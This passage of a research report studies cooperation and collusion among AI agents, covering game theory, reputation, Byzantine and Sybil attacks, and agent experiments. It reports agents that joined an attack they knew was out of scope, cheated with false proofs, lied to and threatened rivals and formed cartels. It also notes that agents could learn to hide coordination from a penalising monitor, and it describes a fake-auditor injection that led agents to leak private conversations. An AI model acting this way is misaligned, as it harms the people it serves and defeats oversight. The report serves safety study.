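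In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue that a sacrifice is not enough to show that an agent cares about others, because the agent may expect a favour in return or expect a copy of itself to pursue the same goal. They propose experiments that change one possible cause at a time. In one scenario, an agent has 9 credits, owes 10 at the end of the round, and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. It chooses between packages of tasks that earn credits for itself and for another model. If it becomes less generous when the other model will not learn of its choice, it was probably expecting a favour in return.

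The same approach could help separate the explanations for the Hugging Face attack.

| Explanation | A change that should reduce coordination if it is right |
|---|---|
| Training to take orders | Use a version of the model that never trained under an orchestrator |
| Shared incentives | Reward each agent only if the others fail |
| Similarity | Mix models that reason differently |
| Imitation | Report that an exploit works but hide how many agents use it |

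Each test has weaknesses. For example, using a mix of models would also introduce differences in training. Perrault and Wilder found that different models cooperate for substantially different reasons, and that changing how the task is described can change behaviour dramatically. The explanation for OpenAI's research model may therefore not hold for the next model. For the attack, shared incentives are the best-supported reason so many agents joined, and training is a plausible reason they let a few coordinators direct them.

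### Is there a critical size for collusion?

Jenkins claims in *Critical Mass* that collusion would appear suddenly and sustain itself once a network passes critical values for the number of agents, the density of their links and the amount they can communicate. Below these values, it would die out. If this were true, operators could prevent collusion by keeping their networks below these values.

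The argument draws on percolation, the study of when scattered links join up into one large cluster. Suppose each agent has an average of 10 random contacts and 5% of agents are willing to collude. A willing agent then has an average of 0.5 willing contacts, so the colluders form small, separate groups. If 20% are willing, the average is 2, and about 80% of the willing agents in a large network belong to a single connected group. Such a group starts to form when the average passes 1, which in this example happens when 10% of agents are willing.

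This is a good account of when potential colluders can reach one another, but agents that can do so may not collude. Jenkins's evidence is theory and simulations in a workshop paper, which usually gets less scrutiny than a full conference paper. Simulations can confirm that a threshold follows from the model's assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold for real agents.

The observed cases do not point to a critical group size. Anthropic's agents colluded in groups as small as three. The German petrol stations described earlier raised their margins more where there were only two competitors. On OpenAI's board, participation in the attack jumped after a technical breakthrough, not because the group had reached a particular size.

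One agent finding an exploit and sharing it could explain such jumps more simply. If each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of finding an exploit, the chance that at least one finds it is about 10% for 100 agents and 70% for 1,200. This risk grows smoothly with group size, but once an agent shares its discovery, the whole group's behaviour can change within minutes. The DeepMind swarm also changed abruptly after a single discovery, while its size and channels stayed the same.

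Adding sellers makes collusion on a high price harder to sustain, but adding agents to a network makes it more likely that one finds an exploit the others can use. Until researchers measure a threshold in networks of real agents, operators should not assume that a network is safe because it is small or sparse.

### Cooperation without collusion

OpenAI's agents shared discoveries, accepted assignments, kept most of their commitments and helped others. The pairs in *CooperBench* lacked these skills when they failed to build software together. Training agents to be better teammates may therefore also make them better at breaking rules together. Anderson warns that agents that readily give up their own task for one assigned by a group are more likely to collude on a large scale. He adds that training agents to communicate efficiently may make their messages harder for people to understand.

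Agents trained to be more competitive and look after their own interests can evidently decide that a cartel serves those interests best. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist manipulation by other agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic blamed this training and other training specific to business, and Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out for Opus 4.8.

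One reply is that agents should learn when to cooperate, not just how much. An agent could help its peers freely within the limits its principal has set and refuse requests that go beyond them. The 24 DeepMind agents that refused to cheat show that this is possible, since they were in the same swarm and ran on the same model as the 14 that cheated. Even OpenAI's agents sometimes held back. One considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but worried that this might be social engineering and asked the board for consent or a veto. METR reports that ethical constraints stopped the agents from going ahead.

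But many of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway, so knowing the limits is not enough. Companies also need to remove the reward for unwanted coordination, for example by taking impossible tasks out of their tests and closing loopholes in their graders. Adding a second AI model during training to penalise such coordination is not enough on its own. Anderson points out that if the coordination still earns a high reward, agents have a reason to learn to hide it.

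Operators can also give objectors some power. If any three agents in DeepMind's swarm could have suspended a proof by complaining, until a person checked it, the 24 objectors could have held up the false proofs. However, three dishonest agents could also have blocked a rival's honest work. The rule would probably have helped less in OpenAI's swarm, where almost every agent on the board joined the attack, so few were left to complain.

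## What keeps self-interested agents cooperating in a large population?

If a buyer's agent and a shop's agent trade only once, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, neither has a reason to be honest. Trade usually continues, though, so a shop that sends inferior shoes today may lose the customer's future business. This threat deters cheating only if the two agents are likely to meet again, which becomes less likely as the population grows.

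### Remembering one's own partners

Let *T* be the payoff from cheating an honest partner, *R* the payoff when both are honest and *P* the payoff when both cheat. In the earlier table, these are 5, 3 and 1. Let δ be the chance that another round follows. Suppose both agents are honest until one cheats, after which both cheat forever. Staying honest earns *R*/(1 − δ) on average. Cheating now earns *T* once and *P* in every later round, or *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well if

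δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, so two agents that expect to play at least two rounds on average can cooperate out of self-interest. Rival sellers can keep prices high without an agreement for the same reason.

Now suppose that *n* agents pair up at random each round and that each remembers only what its own partners did. A cheated agent can retaliate only when it meets the cheat again, and the chance of that in any round is *p* = 1/(*n* − 1). The next meeting comes after exactly *k* rounds with probability *p*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1), and the game lasts that long with probability δ^*k*. Multiplying the two and adding up over all *k* gives the chance that the pair ever meets again:

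*p*δ/(1 − δ + *p*δ).

This effective discount replaces δ in the condition for honesty. The table shows its value when δ is 0.99, which means the game lasts 100 rounds on average.

| Agents | Effective discount | Does honesty pay (threshold 0.5)? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.50 | Only just |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | No |

With these payoffs, the largest population that can stay honest is 1/(1 − δ), which is also the average number of rounds in the game. A thousand agents would need a game that lasts 1,000 rounds on average. Software agents can trade often enough to play that many rounds, but an agent whose principal plans to close its account soon has little to lose by cheating.

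Random pairing is also a pessimistic assumption, since the problem arises when agents deal with strangers. A buyer's agent that always returns to the same five shops buys from each of them often, however many other shops exist.

### Punishment by strangers

Agents that share no records can still punish a cheat collectively. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Michihiro Kandori analysed communities in which any agent that is cheated starts to cheat everyone it meets. Cheating then spreads until it reaches the agent that started it.

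If 1,000 agents follow this rule, the share still honest *t* rounds after the first offence is roughly (1 − 1/1,000)^(2^*t*), which is 60% after nine rounds and 2% after twelve. With a δ of 0.99, the first agent to cheat earns about 137 points in total, compared with 300 for staying honest. The threat therefore deters cheating in a population ten times as large as the largest in which private retaliation works.

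Punishment that spreads from agent to agent has two weaknesses. An agent that has just been cheated may do better by staying honest with everyone else, so the payoffs must make passing the punishment on worthwhile. One mistake can also destroy all cooperation. If each agent cheats by accident once in 10,000 rounds on average, a population of 1,000 has such an accident about every ten rounds.

### Public records

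A public record of who cheated avoids both problems. Any later partner can punish the cheater, and honest agents can go on trusting one another. The chance of meeting the same partner again no longer matters, so the threshold returns to 0.5 at any population size. This works only if the record is accurate, and false identities and planted reviews can corrupt it.

Biologists call this indirect reciprocity: an agent helps a stranger because others will know that it did. Suppose that helping costs *c* and gives the partner a benefit of *b*, and that agents help everyone except known cheats. Let *q* be the chance that a partner knows an agent's record. An honest agent earns *b* − *c* per exchange, whereas a cheat earns *b* whenever its partner has not heard of it, or (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Honesty pays if

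*q* > *c*/*b*.

If careful service costs a shop $1 and is worth $4 to the customer, more than a quarter of customers must know the shop's record for the shop to keep providing it. Population size matters if agents have to gather the records themselves. An agent that can keep track of 50 others knows about half of a population of 100, but only 5% of a population of 1,000. A large network therefore can't rely on gossip alone and needs a shared register.

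It is less clear what the register should contain. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents must also have a reason to punish, since an agent that helps everybody leaves punishment to others. But an agent that refuses to help a cheat looks like a cheat itself if the record shows only the refusal. Fixing this requires the record of the partner it refused and, to judge that record, the records of the partner's own partners.

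### Having fewer neighbours

Cooperation can also survive in a large population if each agent deals with only a few others. In evolutionary models, agents either always help their neighbours or never do, and whatever earns more tends to spread. As *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* sets out, cooperation prevails in a network where everyone has *k* neighbours if

*b*/*c* > *k*.

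This condition does not include the total number of agents. Helpers tend to be next to other helpers, and a defector can exploit only its few neighbors.

The condition depends on how behaviour spreads. It assumes that a random agent drops out and that its neighbours compete to fill the gap. If agents instead compare themselves with their neighbours and may keep their own behaviour, *b*/*c* must exceed *k* + 2. If a successful agent replaces one of its neighbours at random, defection always wins. If each agent has five neighbours and the benefit is six times the cost, cooperation would spread only in the first case. That case resembles firms replacing a failing agent with a copy of a neighbour's, while the last resembles a vendor's successful agent displacing its rivals.

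The formula also assumes that payoffs only weakly influence which behaviours spread and that every agent has the same number of neighbours. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) found in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* that a lone cooperator in an uneven network is more likely to take over if it has many neighbours. According to *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, the threshold in large uneven networks is about the average number of neighbours. It is lower if well-connected agents change their behaviour less often than others, and higher if they change it more often.

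Limiting each agent to a few neighbours to sustain cooperation can slow agreement. Passaro and colleagues' agents agreed on a word almost as fast with 16 neighbours each as when they could all meet. But with 16 neighbours, a favour would have to benefit the recipient by more than 16 times what the giver loses for cooperation to last.

These models hold each agent's neighbours fixed, but *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* argues that cooperation has better prospects when agents can drop partners that cheat. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) let eight agents running on small, older models add and remove links between rounds. Mixed groups cooperated 66% to 76% of the time, depending on the shape of the initial network. Instructions made a bigger difference than network shape. Agents cooperated 65% of the time with neutral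 instructions, 89% when told to maximise their own wealth and 93% when told to maximise society's. Eight agents are too few to test a theory about large populations.

### Do language models respond to these incentives?

Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms across four games, telling every agent to maximise its own points. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the games included a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot, and a trust game, in which one player can invest with another, who can keep the proceeds. In the fourth game, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price, and the one with the lower price takes a bonus from the other.

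In the table, a score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a 1,000-step simulation of a population in which models with higher payoffs gained users.

| Mechanism | How it works | Score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again with a probability of 80% | 0.59 | 0.99 |
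| Reputation, short record | Partners change every round, but each agent sees its partner's recent games | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, long record | Agents also see the games of their partner's earlier partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | Agents may let a mediator play for them under published rules | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

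A mediator can make honesty the better choice even in a single round. Suppose it commits to playing honestly for both agents if both delegate, and to cheating on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. With the payoffs used earlier, two agents that delegate get 3 each. An agent that stays out to cheat gets only 1, because the mediator cheats back. Contracts work like the deposit in the shoe purchase, which made a cheat forfeit 3 points. The agents in the experiment proposed their own mediators or contracts and voted on them.

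Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and reputation with long records can all support full cooperation if the game is likely enough to continue. The large differences in the scores therefore come from how the models used these mechanisms. However, mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central problem. It argues that cooperation depends on which equilibrium a population settles into, and that training agents one at a time cannot determine that.

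Reputation did worst, although in theory it scales best. The agents often misread the records, and they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. In their written reasoning, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions 58% of the time, far more than under any other mechanism. More information made matters worse, and so did a higher chance of further rounds, which should have encouraged cooperation.

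This may be due as much to the design as to the models. Tewolde notes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the agents saw past games but had no way to agree on what counted as good conduct. A simple star rating might have worked better than a list of moves. He stresses that the study compares particular versions of the mechanisms, not reputation or contracts in general.

Mediation and contracts worked less well with weaker models and in games where the two sides have different roles. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. In the trust game, which is asymmetric, only 50–67% of the contracts that most models proposed would have made cooperation the rational choice, compared with 83% of Claude's. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) also reports that agents do poorly in asymmetric bargaining, which is a concern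 for real trade because buyers and sellers are rarely in the same position.

The scores after selection suggest that competition between models can favour cooperation once a mechanism is in place. However, the simulation included only six general-purpose models, none of which had been built to exploit the others.

### A market with cheats in it

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) added such adversaries. Its market had 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3, each able to make one of three goods. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and earned 3 for each unit it consumed of either of the other goods. Every agent therefore had to trade, but it could also take a partner's goods without delivering its own.

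The market ran for 200 rounds. After rounds 50, 100 and 150, Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated, which brought the number of cheaters to four, then eight, then 16, or 47% of the market. The table shows the average total payoff of the honest agents.

| Mechanism | How it works | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program completes the trade if both sides delegate | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents see reputation scores and can drop or add partners | 1,352 |
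| Regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends agents that cheat | 1,288 |
| None | Agents can only talk and remember | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents sign terms with a penalty of 6 points for breach | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Agents see a trust score for every other agent | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A victim pays 1 point to bring a case | 852 |
| Sanctions | An agent pays 1 point to take 3 from another | 685 |

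Honest agents in the market without a formal mechanism earned only 11% less per round at the end than in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats had arrived. Repeated-game theory explains why the loss was so small. Each agent had only seven to nine neighbours, remembered how each had behaved and could warn the whole market, so a formal trust score could add little.

Contracts, the best mechanism in CoopEval, did worse than this baseline in the market. CoopEval's players voted on one contract for a game, while agents in the market had to propose, review and sign a new one for each trade. The market agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 without them. Agents that would have been honest anyway gained nothing from the extra steps, and 21% of the contracts that came due were breached despite the penalty.

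Sanctions and complaints did much worse still. Ng and Shen attribute this to agents that left others to spend points on punishment. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a market where nobody punished anyone should have performed like the baseline. Payoffs under sanctions were already 41% below the baseline in the first 50 rounds, when there were no cheats to punish. The honest agents may have wasted points punishing one another.

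Mediation did best partly because Ng and Shen assumed a mediator that was free, never made a mistake and could not be bribed or hacked. In a real market, a mediator would charge a fee and become the kind of hub that attackers look for.

Ng and Shen then tested the market with mediation against smarter adversaries run by a language model. The most damaging ones mentioned real trades and added claims nobody could check about the motives behind them. They also flooded agents with tempting offers. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% in the rounds after the first adversaries joined, and the honest agents' total payoff was 13.3% lower than with the simple cheats. The market kept working because agents that still trusted each other could trade safely through the mediator.

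These percentages are imprecise because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. One of the weaker attacks appeared to raise honest agents' payoffs by 14%, about as much as the strongest attack lowered them. They also tested the smarter attacks only on mediation, so we don't know whether the other mechanisms would have done better or worse against them.

### The price of preventing a bank run

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does better by cheating, whatever the other agent does. In a bank run, a depositor does best by leaving money in the bank if everyone else does the same, but by withdrawing it if the others are about to withdraw theirs. Depositors therefore need assurance that others will stay more than they need punishment for leaving.

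*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated three problems of this kind with seven models. Fifteen depositors decided whether to withdraw from a bank that had to sell assets at a discount to pay them. Eight creditors decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets would pay out later. Fifteen backers decided whether to pledge money to a project that needed fourteen pledges. In every case, the group could succeed if enough agents cooperated.

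The researchers compared three ways to make binding promises. The bank, borrower or founder could pay agents to commit or ask them to commit without payment, or the agents could form their own coalition. The table shows how often the bank or borrower failed or the project did not launch, across 35 simulations per cell.

| | Bank run | Loan renewal | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | 77% | 83% | 23% |
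| Paid promises | 46% | 49% | 3% |
| Unpaid promises | 29% | 37% | 14% |
| Coalition | 26% | 43% | 14% |

Every kind of promise helped on average, and timing seems to have mattered most. When agents committed more than 45% of the funds in the first three rounds, 82% of the simulations succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. This correlation may not be causal, since cautious models may be both slower to commit and quicker to withdraw. Reaching 45% that early would also be harder for a bank with 15,000 depositors than for one with 15.

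Promising to pay agents to stay adds to the bank's debts, which the simulation counts when it checks whether the bank is solvent. Across the three problems, paid promises left the bank, borrower or founder no better off than before, with a normalised payoff of about 0.35. Unpaid promises raised the payoff to 0.62, and coalitions raised it to 0.67.

Promises also restrict an agent's freedom to leave. An agent that had accepted payment could not withdraw, and members of a coalition had to give notice and could not rejoin. If the bank fails anyway, the agents that promised to stay still have their money in it, a risk their principals may not have agreed to.

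Some groups ended up worse off. With Claude Sonnet, the project had never launched before. Paid promises got it launched in all five simulations, but the group's total payoff fell slightly. With unpaid promises, the project still never launched and the payoff fell by a quarter, since money waiting in an underfunded project earns nothing elsewhere. One GPT model failed in every bank run, with or without a coalition.

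All agents in each simulation ran on the same model, so they may have panicked together more than agents running on different models would. The failure rates are therefore a poor guide to real banks. The comparison between mechanisms is more informative, and its main pattern persisted when Fu and colleagues made the financial conditions easier or harder for four of the models.

### What no contract can specify

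A contract can reward only what someone can observe and verify. Suppose a supplier's agent updates a customer's software, and half of the updates are risky. Extra testing of an update costs the supplier $2. It saves the customer $10 if the update is risky and nothing otherwise. Only the supplier's agent knows which updates are risky.

A bonus for testing has to apply to every update or to none. If the bonus is more than $2, the supplier tests everything and wastes $2 on half of the updates. If it is less, the supplier tests nothing and the pair loses a net $8 on the other half. The larger bonus is the better contract, but it still loses an average of $1 per update.

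Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, generalise this argument. Let *W*\* be the highest total payoff possible in a given situation, and *W*(*M*) the highest that self-interested agents can reach in equilibrium under mechanism *M*. The cooperation gap is the average difference across situations:

Δ(*M*) = E[*W*\* − *W*(*M*)].

If the best action differs between situations that the mechanism must treat alike, the rule will be wrong in at least one of them. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap is then above zero for every mechanism they consider realistic.

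The proof depends on the strong assumption that, under every such mechanism, the best outcome is not an equilibrium in some situations. This assumption is close to the conclusion, so the theorem does not establish how common or how large such gaps are. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can disappear if payments can depend on the right outcome. In the software example, a $10 fine for each failure would make the supplier test exactly the risky updates, but only if a court could tell whether the update or the customer's own code had caused the failure.

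They propose to close the gap with prosocial agents, which value the group's payoff as well as their own. Such an agent maximises

*u* + λ*W*,

where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is the group's total and λ is the weight it gives the group. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual honesty becomes an equilibrium once λ is at least 2. The agent then cares about its partner's payoff two-thirds as much as its own. A prosocial supplier would test the risky updates without a bonus, because $10 for the customer outweighs its own $2.

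Huang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, by having pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent also chose how much effort to make, which the contract between them could not cover. When a program enforced the contracts, agents told to be selfish reached 39% of the best possible result, while agents told to maximise the group's total reached almost 100%. The selfish agents mostly kept to the terms of the contract but made less effort. Without the hidden effort, the gap between the two groups shrank to 16 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

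In a second experiment, agents shared a fishing ground. They could have written a contract for the ideal catch, but they set far too cautious limits and seldom revised them. When the fish grew back at a steady rate, enforced contracts reduced the total catch compared with no contract. The poor results therefore partly reflect the agents' lack of skill in writing contracts, which better models may overcome.

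The experiments are weaker evidence for prosocial *training*, because Huang and colleagues used prompts to tell some agents to be selfish and others to help the group. Agents given neither instruction are a more natural comparison. In the game with hidden effort, these agents reached 9% of the best result without a contract and 89% after agreeing to one that nobody enforced. For ordinary agents, an agreement may achieve most of what stronger prosocial values would.

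### Can others exploit a prosocial agent?

An agent that cares about everyone unconditionally is easy to exploit. For example, an agent might value its partner's payoff two-thirds as much as its own and face a partner that always cheats. If the agent stays honest, it gets 0 and its partner gets 5, an outcome the agent values at 3.3. If the agent cheats too, each gets 1, an outcome it values at 1.7. The agent will therefore stay honest in every round, and its partner will get 5 each time.

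In CoopEval, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated without a mechanism. It scored −0.13, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, and simulated selection then eliminated it. Even under contracts, Claude sometimes lost points by being too nice. It scored 0.56, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated.

Huang and colleagues concede that a single defector can cause a group of prosocial agents to collapse. They estimate that λ is close to zero for four of their five models, all except the old GPT-4o. A company that trained its agents to be prosocial might therefore send them into a market where few other agents are prosocial.

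Valuing the group's total payoff also conflicts with an agent's duty to its principal. If the woman in the shoe purchase pays $100 instead of $60, she loses $40 and the shop gains $40, so the total is the same. An agent that cared only about the total would have no reason to bargain for her. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing games in which the best result for the group was also fair and best for each member.

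One defence is to cooperate only with agents that can prove they are prosocial. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code before working together. The three firms in the shoe purchase would probably refuse to reveal their agents' code, and an agent could behave differently after passing the inspection. Agents may also trust such proof too readily. Tewolde reports that agents cooperated more when told that their partner made similar decisions, and that a random similarity score had nearly the same effect as a meaningful one.

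Prosocial agents might instead persuade the others to cooperate. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a single agent trained to cooperate could spread cooperation to untrained agents through conversation alone. They used a prisoner's dilemma between teams, where the untrained agents had no special reason to resist. An agent whose principal profits from cheating may be harder to persuade, and Tewolde argues that we cannot assume every participant in an open network has the same values.

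A safer approach is to limit what an agent can lose by being generous. In the software example, the two firms could leave the payment to a mediator and rely on the supplier's goodwill only for the extra testing. A customer that exploited this goodwill would cost the supplier at most $2 per update, and the supplier could stop the extra testing once it noticed. Ng and Shen propose testing mediation together with prosocial agents, but every honest agent in their market had instructions to care only about itself.

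## How can a network tolerate liars and fake identities?

Voting, reputation and public records all depend on what participants report, so they fail if too many participants lie or if one party secretly controls many of them. Long before language models existed, computer scientists worked out how many liars a group can withstand. They also found that this tolerance offers little protection unless something limits how many identities each party can have.

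### Three generals and a traitor

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave the name "Byzantine" to faults in which a member may do anything, including tell different lies to different peers. In its example, a commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, but some of them, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they follow the order he sent.

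With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. If Lieutenant 2 is the liar, the second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack, so Lieutenant 1 must attack whenever the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 2 says. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to retreat. A treacherous commander can then order Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and both will obey.

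A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three reports and make the same choice.

In general, a group of *n* members can withstand *f* liars only if

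*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

To see why, imagine a method that let six generals withstand two traitors. Three generals could use it by each playing two of the six roles. One traitor among the three would control only two roles, so the method would protect three generals from one traitor, which is impossible.

Protection also takes many messages. The original method needs 9 messages for four generals with one traitor, but 3,609 for ten generals with three. Later methods need far fewer.

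Unforgeable digital signatures make the problem easier because they expose a commander who signs two different orders. But a liar can still tell everyone the same lie, so a group that decides by majority vote needs more honest members than liars, or *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1. Pease, Shostak and Lamport had already given this lower figure in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980).

### What 50 fake identities can do

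These limits depend on the number of members, but in a Sybil attack one party controls many accounts, and each counts as a separate member. Suppose 100 honest agents use a method without signatures. With 49 fake accounts, the group has 149 members and needs at least 148, so it can withstand the attack. With 50, it has 150 members but needs 151, so it can't. If the agents sign their messages and decide by majority, they can withstand 99 fake accounts but not 100.

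The network's security therefore depends on what an identity costs. If an account costs $1, an attacker can overcome the 100 honest agents for $50, while the honest agents together have paid $100 to join. If accounts are free, the attack costs almost nothing.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines whether participants can detect fake identities without a central authority. One approach is to give every account a test that requires computing power. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as 50 members. Every account must also take the test at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can use the same computer to pass it for one account after another, without limit.

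Letting members vouch for newcomers can increase the number of fake identities. If a newcomer needs only three members to vouch for it, an attacker with three accepted accounts can admit as many more as it likes. Even an attacker that can pass only one test at a time can gain many identities if honest members test newcomers at different times. For example, if there are 100 honest members and a newcomer needs five to vouch for it, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of five and get 20 identities accepted.

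Douceur concludes that a large network cannot rule out Sybil attacks without an authority that certifies identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. A network can still increase the resources such an attack requires.

Small groups are vulnerable even when the whole network is within the limit. If a third of all accounts are fake and an agent asks five accounts at random, there is a 21% chance that most of the five are fake. An attacker that can choose which accounts the agent asks needs only a few fake accounts to form a majority.

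### Agreement on a wrong answer

Byzantine agreement ensures that honest members reach the same decision, but the decision can still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a missile defence system with several computers and one radar. If the radar is faulty, the computers can all agree on a meaningless reading, so the system also needs several radars. Similarly, five honest agents that look up a price on the same hacked website will agree on a false price.

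The one-third limit also assumes that someone knows in advance how many members may fail at once. A hundred agents can withstand 33 faults, but if 34 of them run on the same model, a single misreading by that model can make all 34 fail together, exceeding the limit without any attacker. Much of today's agent traffic seems to come from a few suppliers, so this is a realistic concern.

Communication between copies may not correct a shared mistake. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

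*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further and calls the classical guarantees inapplicable to language-model agents, partly because the agents' outputs vary and their reasoning is hard to inspect. This makes liars harder to recognise and may split the votes of honest agents. But it does not invalidate the mathematics, which allows faulty members to behave in any way, and an ordinary program can exchange and count the votes.

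The survey's other, more serious reason is that the number of compromised agents can grow during an attack. If each compromised agent compromises two others per round, an attack that starts with one agent would pass the limit of 33 in about four rounds. Voting therefore works only alongside measures that stop attacks from spreading.

Leaving the whole process to language models is riskier than using a program. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50. The group had 50 rounds to agree on one of the starting numbers, and no agent had a stake in which one. Even without liars, only 41.6% of groups succeeded. The rate was 67.4% with the model Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16.

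Hostile agents made agreement rarer, mostly by stalling it. They seldom got the group to settle on an invalid number. Stalling was easy because two-thirds of all agents had to vote to stop, so in a group of eight honest agents and four hostile ones, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop if the hostile ones refused. Both models are small, and the hostile agents could not send different messages to different peers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the best current models would cope with a full Byzantine attack.

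### False witnesses

Microsoft Research tested two attacks that exploit trust on its internal platform, where agents could vote and comment on one another's posts. In one, an attacker got an agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The accuser wrote 108 of them, and other agents invented evidence, including a claim that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

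The attacker never posted in public, so it did not risk its own reputation. A check for fake identities would not have stopped the agents that joined in, because they were genuine. A low score also restricted an agent's access to some of the platform's tools, so a campaign like this could leave an innocent agent unable to work.

The other attack did use fake identities. One attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, which required only the standard procedure. Each contacted the victims about the same invented audit and named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One named five agents it had exchanged private messages with and summarised each conversation. Another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions.

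Seeking corroboration made these victims less safe because the attacker supplied the peers who confirmed the request. Suppose that one in ten audit requests is genuine, and that an independent peer would confirm 90% of genuine requests but only 10% of false ones. Two independent confirmations would then raise the chance that a request is genuine from 10% to 90%. But if the attacker controls both peers and they confirm every false request, the chance is only about 8%. An agent that thinks the peers are independent will be 90% confident and hand over the data, whereas an agent that never asked would still put the chance at 10%.

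Some agents refused, and one remarked that "a chorus is not a credential". A safer check would use a contact the sender did not provide, such as the agent's own principal or the platform operator.

### One liar or one decisive fact

These attacks suggest that agents should be more suspicious, but suspicion has drawbacks too. Anthropic ran one experiment that rewards doubt and another that rewards trust.

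In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions about things it could not see, such as which of two routes was faster. Four scripted scouts each reported part of the truth, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not told that a scout might lie, but the reports overlapped, so it could spot the liar by comparing them. In the routing task, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the lying rate rose, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the accuracy of a listener that ignores the liar as soon as two other scouts contradict it.

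In the second experiment, described earlier, groups of four had to pool their facts to choose between two options. To choose correctly, a group had to trust members whose facts went against what everyone already knew. Only the Mythos 5 groups usually did so. Groups running on the other models did worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

When an agent hears three peers support option A and one support option B, it can be hard to tell whether the lone dissenter is lying or has the decisive fact. Suppose each is true half the time. An agent that always ignores dissenters is then right half the time, and so is one that always believes them. Believing them at random 30% of the time gives 70% accuracy when the dissenter is lying and 30% when the dissenter is right, which is still 50% overall. To do better, the agent has to tell the cases apart, for example by checking the dissenter's claim.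 If its checks are right 80% of the time in both cases, it chooses correctly 80% of the time in both.

Berdoz and colleagues found that telling Qwen3-14B agents that liars might be present cut their rate of agreement from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were no liars. A warning about a specific kind of attack, such as the warning described earlier against self-spreading ideas, may reduce agreement less than this general one did.

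Mythos 5 did best in both of Anthropic's experiments, so better judgement can improve both results at once. But Anthropic argues that people also rely on institutions, which agents mostly lack. A court, for example, gives less weight to a witness with something to gain but still protects a lone witness.

### What can an identity prove?

Six technical defences could help fill the gap. Their costs depend on how an operator builds them, so the comparison below is rough.

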